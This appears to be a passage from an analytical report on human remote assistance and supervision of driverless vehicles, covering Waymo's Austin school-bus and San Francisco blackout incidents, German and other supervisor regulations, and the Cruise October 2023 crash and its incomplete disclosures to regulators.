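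The prompt's wording may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "no" could mean either a different vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. If yes and no were the only choices, an assistant with a poor view had no accurate answer. It would be safer to ask the two questions separately and to offer a "cannot tell" answer that keeps the car stopped.

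### Why the ADS did not reject the answer

Waymo had told Markey that its ADS can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. In Austin, the ADS had stopped for the bus without help, so it had some evidence that it should stay there. The NTSB has not explained why the ADS followed the remote assistant's answer despite that evidence.

One safeguard would be for the ADS to require more certainty before it moves. Let *p* be the probability that the signals are active after the assistant has answered. Waiting is the better choice whenever

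*p* × (cost of passing active signals) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of waiting unnecessarily).

Suppose that passing active signals is a thousand times worse than an unnecessary wait. The car should then move only if *p* is below about 0.1 per cent. If the ADS starts with *p* at 50 per cent and the assistant is right 99 per cent of the time, a "No" reduces *p* to 1 per cent, which is still ten times too high, so the car should stay.

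A second "No" from another assistant would reduce *p* to about 0.01 per cent, which is low enough, but only if the two assistants make mistakes independently. They might not if they are looking at the same obstructed view. A picture from a different camera, or one taken a few seconds later, would help more than a second look at the same picture. The Waymo had no passenger to delay, so it could have waited for either.

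### The recall concerned a different fault

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier over a school bus fault that did not involve remote assistants. It had programmed the ADS to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

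Waymo identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district, Austin ISD, discovered more violations only after an incident in Atlanta prompted it to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo. In a letter to Waymo, the district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software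 updates were in place, although some of the cars involved may not have received the updates yet.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The January incident happened at 7:55 on a school morning, so Waymo was evidently still driving at those hours. On 23 January, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded to the Austin incidents by saying that its cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Education Week, 2026).

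The software update did not end the violations. The NTSB is also investigating one on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to review the video.

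NHTSA has not published how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant. The number matters because a software update that makes the ADS wait for a school bus cannot help if an assistant then tells it that the bus has no active signals. Retraining the assistant would not correct a badly worded question either.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, which they could usually do without help. But in some cases the ADS sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the answer.

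The times in this table come from Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are dark, but Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
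| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for Natoma Street; a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
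| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some also had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.

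In the remaining 64 or so cases, someone had to collect the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had moved 62 of the cars and first responders had moved two. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved a vehicle, and thinks staff were too busy to record others.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. The SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The ambulance's delay is easier to attribute because the obstacle is named in the dispatch records.

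Waymo's emergency hotline also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the emergency service was handling about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day. Six months earlier, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help.

Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also waited for confirmation as designed,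 but Waymo had too few people available to answer and kept offering rides for almost an hour after the cars' requests surged.

### How a queue forms

An example with invented request rates shows how quickly remote assistance can break down. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and every answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is

3,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026. If an average of 25 agents are busy and cars send requests independently of each other, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about five (the square root of 25). Seventy is nine standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would almost never keep all the agents busy.

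In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent. If every car sends four an hour, the work requires 100 agents. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400 of the 12,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the queue initially grows by 60 cars a minute. In less than six minutes, a car joining the queue waits more than two minutes.

A car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. This happens when only 2,100 cars are still driving, because they send the 8,400 requests an hour that the agents can handle. The shortage of 30 agents leaves the other 900 cars, almost a third of the fleet, stationary at any given moment, and each request takes about six and a half minutes to resolve.

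A surge in one city can have the same effect. If 829 of the 3,000 cars are in a blackout and the others each send one request an hour, those others occupy 18 agents, leaving 52 for the cars in the blackout. Those 52 agents can handle at most about seven and a half requests an hour from each car, or one every eight minutes. A car crossing a district full of dark traffic signals might easily reach that rate.

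The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the same invented rates, a fleet that size would need 37 agents on average and 150 in a fourfold surge.

In an article for Stanford CIS, law professor Bryant Walker Smith also pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking each other. An agent may answer one car's request promptly, but that car still cannot move if the car in front is waiting for a different agent. Smith suggests that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each vehicle as independent. The order in which agents answer requests can therefore matter as much as the number of agents.

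### Waymo's changes and the city's doubts

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in these requests now triggers an internal alert. In the example above, if cars needed confirmation only a quarter as often, the demand in a surge would fall from 100 agents back to 25.

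The alert may be equally valuable, because a queue can form within minutes and Waymo needs to pause the service or bring in more staff before the first complaints arrive.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including better training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. The fire and emergency departments had recommended connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software, but he would not commit to doing so.

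Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location "had no implications" in the power cut. Jain is probably right, since the long waits came from a queue that agents in Arizona would also have faced. Mahmood had a stronger case about the hotline. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

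To plan for the next surge, cities also need companies to disclose more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released the total three weeks later, but not where each car stopped or for how long. The city wants those details, along with emergency plans that companies would have to test in joint exercises. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote operations.

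### When an ambulance needs the road

Moving a stalled car is most urgent when it blocks an emergency crew, but it can take several steps. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If these fail, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car either, they may release it so a firefighter can drive it away. Each failed step delays the crew and occupies someone it needs elsewhere.

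In early March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got into the Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo's remote assistants normally only give advice, so nobody at the remote assistance centre could simply take over the driving. Texas has since tightened its rules on robotaxis and first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

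Remote staff were more useful after a crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. The NTSB found that an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Staff had only one car to handle and had time to choose where to put it.

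Better software could spare emergency crews some of these calls, but only if it follows their directions. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all its driverless vehicles because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers. The problem resembles the school bus fault, in which the car also stopped correctly but then moved off too soon.

### Answering faster without answering worse

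Some ways to shorten a queue would make wrong answers more likely. In the staffing example, cutting the time per answer from 30 seconds to 20 would reduce the agents needed in the surge from 100 to 67, just within the 70 on duty. But an agent who hurries is more likely to overlook a stop arm behind a passing car.

Waymo can avoid much of this conflict by handling the two kinds of request differently. Dark signals are common in a power cut and look much alike, so better software can reduce the number of requests about them. Requests about school buses need slower, more careful answers. If they made up one in a hundred requests, having a second agent check each of them would add only about 1 per cent to the workload. They also come mostly at predictable hours, so Waymo could schedule extra staff.

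The car's behavior while it waits also needs to depend on where it is. Staying put on East Oltorf Street would have meant a delay of a few seconds, but at a junction in San Francisco it held up ambulances and buses. An ADS that predicts a long wait should therefore try to leave the junction before stopping, or avoid entering the area.

Agents can train individually to avoid the Austin error, using recordings of partly hidden school buses and practising admitting uncertainty. Preparing for a surge in requests involves the whole centre, including the hotline staff and the managers who decide when to suspend the service. Waymo could rehearse a surge by sending off-duty agents more simulated requests than they can handle, mostly about dark traffic signals but with a few about school buses. This would show how long the cars waited and how many more mistakes the agents made as the queue grew.

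## What the law demands of supervisors: Germany and others

In Austin and San Francisco, Waymo's managers decided who could work as a remote assistant, how to train assistants and how many to have on duty. German law regulates some of these matters. Every driverless vehicle there must have a technical supervisor who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres for it from outside. The supervisor must normally be an engineer or a certified technician.

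Germany's parliament created the supervisor's role in 2021. The Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) sets out the supervisor's duties, and its implementing ordinance (Gesetze im Internet, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022) sets out the qualifications. Parliament last amended both in May 2026.

Companies have had little chance to apply these rules outside trials. No vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in late April 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the German parliament's research service. About 250 vehicles had permits for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions.

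### What a technical supervisor does

Suppose a removal van blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and a solid line forbids the shuttle to cross into the next one. Under the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle and its supervisor would deal with this as follows:

1. The automated driving system (ADS) brings the shuttle to a minimal risk condition, because it could continue only by breaking traffic law.
2. The supervisor contacts the passengers immediately.
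3. The ADS proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends data about the scene.
4. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
5. The ADS carries it out.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when the ADS cannot cope for some other reason. The ADS must first check the manoeuvre and stop the vehicle instead if it would endanger anyone. Like the American companies' similar safeguard, this check gives little protection when the supervisor misreads an ambiguous scene.

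The condition about the data could have helped in Austin. An assistant who could not see whether the school bus had its stop arms out would have had to leave the car where it was.

In regular service, German law requires that the vehicle be able to drive without permanent monitoring. The supervisor must deactivate the ADS when the system signals that this is necessary, so the law does not rely on the supervisor's vigilance. For a test of a driverless vehicle, however, the ordinance requires a technical supervisor on the spot to monitor it permanently, and someone there must be able to override the system. This job is much like the one Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe.

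Before ending a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle has stopped, the supervisor must investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the cause was a defect, the supervisor must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired.

These investigations could help a company find recurring faults, but they would be hard to keep up in a crisis. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut. If each had counted as a minimal risk condition and taken three minutes to investigate, supervisors would have needed about 80 hours. The ordinance partly allows for this, because the company must immediately remove a stopped vehicle that endangers or obstructs traffic, and the supervisor can investigate afterwards from the stored data.

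### Qualifications, training and background checks

Germany has separate rules for technical supervisors, their assistants, and remote drivers. The rules for remote drivers come from the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). In this table, the keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle and is responsible for it.

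| | Technical supervisor | Supervisor's assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education or experience | Degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering | Three years' work in transport or with motor vehicles | At least 21 years old |
| Training | From the manufacturer, on the vehicle | From the manufacturer at least once a year, with a practical test | From the keeper, on the vehicle |
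| Driving licence | For the vehicle's class | For the vehicle's class, if the assistant approves manoeuvres or drives manually | For the vehicle's class, held for at least three years |
| Who engages them | The keeper | The supervisor, with the keeper's consent | The keeper, as an employee |
| Vehicles at once | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | One |

Technical supervisors must also be reliable. They submit a certificate of conduct, which shows criminal convictions, along with their entries in the driving licence and driver fitness registers. Anyone with more than three penalty points is unsuitable, whereas ordinary drivers lose their licence at eight.

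Despite the engineering requirement, an engineer does not have to answer every request. A former bus driver with three years' experience could approve manoeuvres as an assistant, so a company could employ a few engineers and a larger number of experienced drivers. Waymo has a somewhat similar arrangement, with a senior team for its hardest cases.

The assistants' yearly test must include simulated malfunctions, so rehearsing them is a legal duty, whereas the voluntary standards for safety drivers only recommend it. The ordinance seems to require this test only of the assistants. The supervisor must have completed the manufacturer's training, but the same paragraph does not require repeating it, even though the software may change several times a year.

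It also seems odd that someone who approves a manoeuvre may need an engineering qualification, while someone who steers a car through traffic from an office does not. The difference makes some sense, because a remote driver needs to see the road and control the vehicle, while a technical supervisor also has to interpret status signals and work out why the vehicle stopped. But for the quickest decisions, such as judging whether a gap is wide enough or whether a police officer is waving the car on, years of driving are probably more useful than an engineering degree.

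### Who employs, equips and insures them

A keeper who does not act as technical supervisor must appoint a suitable person and provide the rooms and computer systems for the work. The Road Traffic Act has a data protection rule for supervisors who are the keeper's own employees, which suggests that the keeper may also appoint an outsider. The keeper must still ensure that someone does the supervisor's work.

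The keeper also pays for the technical supervisor's liability insurance. When parliament created the supervisor's role in 2021, it amended the Compulsory Insurance Act to require the keeper's policy to cover the supervisor.

After a crash, the injured person can claim from the vehicle's keeper without proving that anyone was at fault. For automated vehicles, parliament doubled the maximum compensation for injuries to 10 million euros. The technical supervisor is personally liable only for negligently or intentionally breaching a duty, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A driver is in a weaker position, because German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless they can show otherwise. The law firm CMS explains in its commentary *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* that this presumption also applies to remote drivers.

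This division seems fair, since the remote driver controls the vehicle from moment to moment and the supervisor does not. It is also more lenient toward supervisors than the Chinese rule that made safety drivers responsible for violations the software caused. A supervisor who expected such blame might stop vehicles too often.

### How many vehicles one person may supervise

The German rules don't limit how many vehicles each technical supervisor can oversee. The vehicles must be able to drive without permanent monitoring, so one person can in principle supervise several.

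The law does, however, indirectly limit how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee. To get approval for an operating area, the keeper must prove that it will be possible to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres there "zu jeder Zeit" (at any time). The authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer assured. Read strictly, the phrase would prevent even two vehicles from sharing a supervisor, because both might need help at the same moment, but Parliament is very unlikely to have intended that.

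A looser reading would allow some requests to wait. If each vehicle sends one request an hour and each answer takes two minutes, a supervisor with five vehicles is busy for ten minutes an hour, so about one request in six arrives while the supervisor is dealing with another. With 15 vehicles, it is one in two. Whether such waits are acceptable depends on where the vehicles stop, so it makes sense to set the number of vehicles per supervisor separately for each area. The authorities can attach conditions to an approval, so they could set a maximum.

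The disadvantage is that different authorities may set different limits. In Germany, the states approve operating areas on most roads. A 2024 study by the Fraunhofer research organisation found that companies already feared differences in procedure between states, according to a summary by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

Regulators can check afterwards how much help the vehicles needed. Under the Road Traffic Act, keepers must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, every command sent to the vehicle from outside, and the latency of the connection. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data when it needs them to monitor safety, and may share non-personal data with universities for research. Waymo told Senator Markey that such figures are trade secrets. This approach would largely answer that objection, because a regulator can examine the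 figures without publishing them.

### Remote drivers

Germany's remote-driving rules took effect on 1 December 2025 and expire five years later. Both the driver and the equipment must be in Germany, so a German company could not have cars driven from a centre in the Philippines. The driver's licence must come from the European Union, the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The list of qualifications for technical supervisors contains no rule about location.

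Remote drivers must meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers, and must be able to make out the relevant details on the screen. They must also follow the usual limits on driving time and rest. Their training must cover handing control back and forth, communicating with passengers and police, motion sickness caused by the video, and how latency arises and how to compensate for it. The keeper must check regularly that they still drive safely, for example by recording trips or testing them in a simulator.

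The most precise rule concerns latency. The time for the picture to reach the driver's screen and the time for a command to reach the vehicle may add up to no more than 0.2 seconds. If the total delay *L* is longer, the driver has to slow down from the current speed *v* to

*v* × 0.2 ÷ *L*.

At this speed, the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have at its original speed with a delay of 0.2 seconds. For an original speed of 50 kilometres an hour, that distance is 2.8 metres. The driver would have to slow to 40 kilometres an hour with a delay of 0.25 seconds, and to about 26 with the 0.38 seconds of a connection like Motional's.

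The formula keeps the extra distance constant, but a remote driver still sees a child step into the road later than a driver in the car would. The workstation therefore has to display the vehicle's total stopping distance, including the part caused by latency.

Bundesgesetzblatt also requires each keeper to commission independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and the remote drivers, and whether the rules themselves are appropriate. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so no final report can be due before December 2028.

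### California, Britain and Texas

Other jurisdictions put more of the responsibility on the company and specify less about its staff.

California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required each "remote operator" to hold the right class of driving licence and complete the company's own training programme, but did not require a degree or a minimum number of hours. The term covered both people who could drive the car and people who only monitored it and communicated with its passengers, although these jobs need different skills. The state's current rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants separately. California also regulates results. For example, first responders must by law be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Companies can choose how to meet that limit, and cities can check compliance by timing the response.

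Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with no "user-in-charge", meaning that nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle. A licensed operator must have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during these journeys. The Act does not specify what the operator's staff must have studied, how many vehicles each may supervise or what licence they need. It leaves the details of licensing to regulations. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

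The British approach has an advantage when several people contribute to a failure. In San Francisco, the long waits resulted from decisions about software, staffing and the hotline, which no individual assistant controlled. A regulator that can suspend the operator's licence has power over the managers who made those decisions. German authorities can similarly withdraw approval for an operating area, but they also have to check individual supervisors' diplomas.

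Texas law requires the least of individual supervisors. Since 2026, under a law passed the year before, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. They must confirm that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and give first responders a plan that explains how to reach a support specialist by telephone while the vehicles are operating. The law does not ensure that the specialist can read a scene correctly or has the authority to move the car.

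### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act sets general rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The requirement for authority is useful because even a well-trained supervisor can do little if only a manager may suspend the service.

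What this means for a robotaxi company is less clear. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, citing a legal journal, write that the Act classes autonomous driving systems as high-risk. That is true of systems covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, but the Act exempts them from nearly all its direct duties. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include designing systems for human oversight, but not the separate duty on users to assign competent, trained people to carry it out.

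The Act's duties do apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. A control-room operator who oversees AI-controlled traffic signals may therefore have a stronger right to training under the Act than a remote assistant who advises a driverless car.

The duty to give staff enough AI literacy took effect on 2 February 2025. It applies to transport companies that use AI for scheduling or customer service, even if their vehicles are exempt. The rules for high-risk traffic management systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027. It also proposed dropping the companies' literacy duty and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

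### A comparison with drones

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. At each company, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all flights, and flight coordinators would oversee individual flights and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate, but the company would have to ensure that the people in both had the right knowledge and training.

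The proposal divides work much as Germany does between supervisor and assistant, but it does not require a degree for the senior role. It also drops the traditional qualification for the job, which would be like Germany not requiring remote assistants to have a driving licence. This is reasonable if staff cannot fly the drone by hand and only choose among commands such as "land" or "return". A drone can also usually stay away from people, unlike a robotaxi on a city street.

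### Qualifications or results

German companies consider the qualifications required of technical supervisors too high, according to the Fraunhofer study. They say the same of the requirement that staff who check vehicles before each day's service be master mechanics or have an equivalent qualification. The ride company MOIA complains more generally that Europe concentrates on regulation while the United States and China benefit from a leaner approach.

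Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, argues that recurring duties should depend on risk. It calls a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate and the compulsory daily test drive unnecessary, because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. This argument is good where the diagnostics can detect a fault, but weaker where the diagnostics themselves are faulty or the engineers did not anticipate the fault.

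In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Straßenverkehr-Fernlenkverordnung* (2024), the freight association DSLV objected to draft remote-driving rules that made training the job of the keeper, the company responsible for the vehicle. It argued that haulage, car hire and car-sharing firms could not set up training centres or employ instructors. The final version kept the requirement. That may favour large fleets, but it also means that the keeper cannot blame a driving school for a badly trained driver.

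There is little evidence that the staffing rules are what keeps driverless vehicles off German roads. The Bundestag's Wissenschaftliche Dienste conclude from studies and industry statements that the greatest obstacle seems to be the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards. Staffing rules are part of that problem, since Bitkom wants the requirements for technical supervision harmonised too. However, a common standard could be as strict as the German one.

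An authority can check fixed qualifications before any vehicle enters service, and a company can't save money by cutting training to a day or two. But if the qualifications cover only education, they don't measure the skills supervisors need, such as noticing a school bus's stop arm behind a passing car. No study of takeovers or vigilance suggests that engineers are better at this than bus drivers.

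Regulating results avoids this problem, but serious mistakes are rare and therefore hard to measure. A company would need about 300,000 consecutive answers without a dangerous mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong. Somebody would also have to review every answer, since a wrong one that causes no crash may go unnoticed. By the time a regulator had enough data, the software and the staff might have changed.

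A practical test avoids much of this difficulty. An examiner can show a hundred assistants the same partly hidden school bus and count how many admit they are unsure. Germany's yearly test with simulated malfunctions comes closest to this, and is probably worth more than the degree. But the manufacturer provides the training that ends with the test and has an interest in getting its vehicles on the road, and the ordinance sets no pass mark. An independent examiner with a published standard would make the test much more convincing, and might let Germany relax the engineering requirement for supervisors who mainly judge traffic.

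## Auditing a driving system: the Cruise crash of October 2023

It takes an auditor to check whether a company's account of its own cars is true, whereas an examiner can test whether a remote assistant recognises a half-hidden school bus. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise told reporters about the stop but not the dragging.

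The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid robotaxi rides. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and drew safety lessons, which was not the purpose of either report.

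### How the car misread its own collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

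This table counts the seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The automated driving system (ADS) begins to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
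| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 m (20 feet) further on | 0 |

The ADS worked out where a collision had happened from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The ADS placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS did not accept the position and drove on. If either the collision reading or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where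 it was.

Uber's software in Tempe went wrong partly because it kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. Cruise's software misjudged where the pedestrian was. It also lost track of what kind of object she was, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response after the impact, because the ADS treated everything except a vehicle as a possible person.

The car could have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because her body resisted its movement, and the wheel sensors registered a fault. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera the whole time. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

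Koopman also criticises the car's behaviour before the impact. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because the ADS predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. The ADS was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other.

### Who knew about the dragging

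At least four sources of information about the dragging were available before Cruise met any regulator.

| Time | What somebody learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds; one saw the woman on the bonnet and heard bumps, another saw the car pulling over | A Cruise employee interviewed them on 10 and 12 October |
| About 10:17 pm | A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from the car | His photographs reached a Cruise database by 2:23 am |
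| 2:14 am | The full 45-second video from nine cameras became available | No employee received a notification until 6:28 am |
| 3:45 am | The director of systems integrity deduced from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath | He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees in it |

The remote assistants' recollections come from an interviewer's notes. Quinn Emanuel could not check them, because Cruise had laid off many staff by the time the firm learned of the two assistants, and one declined to talk while the other did not reply. Even so, people with a live view of the crash knew within seconds that something was badly wrong, while the company needed more than six hours to work it out from data.

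Managers were meanwhile preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. At 12:16 am, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not know about the dragging. More than 100 people heard about it at a 6 am meeting. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 but decided not to change the public statement, and staff kept giving reporters the line that afternoon.

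The line was accurate for about a twentieth of a second, the time the car stood still before it moved off. This makes the discrepancy harder to catch than an outright invention. An auditor who checked only whether the car had stopped after the impact would find the stop in the log and accept the line. It is more useful to follow the record until the car stops for good.

### What regulators saw

On 3 October, Cruise staff held four meetings with officials. They planned each time to play the full video and wait for questions. In the meeting with NHTSA, the presenter's internet connection kept failing. He paused the video after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although notes from the preparatory meeting describe it as the "biggest issue".

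California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered showing the full version, but one agreed with the department. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer but could not determine which file he had played. The company had logged the car's movements to the hundredth of a second, but it had no record of what it had shown the regulator. The video played properly only in the last meeting, with the city's transport agency, police and fire department, where the officials discussed the dragging.

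NHTSA received the video file at 1:40 pm. Less than an hour later it received Cruise's written crash report, which left out the dragging, although the agency asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. By 13 October an NHTSA official had noticed the discrepancy and told Cruise that the car had started up again and dragged the pedestrian.

The written report shows how information can get lost between colleagues. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report. The deputy general counsel, who had taken part in that morning's discussion of the "biggest issue", approved a draft that did not mention it. Before filing the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this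 as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a written report to NHTSA until 3 November, after General Motors had urged it to.

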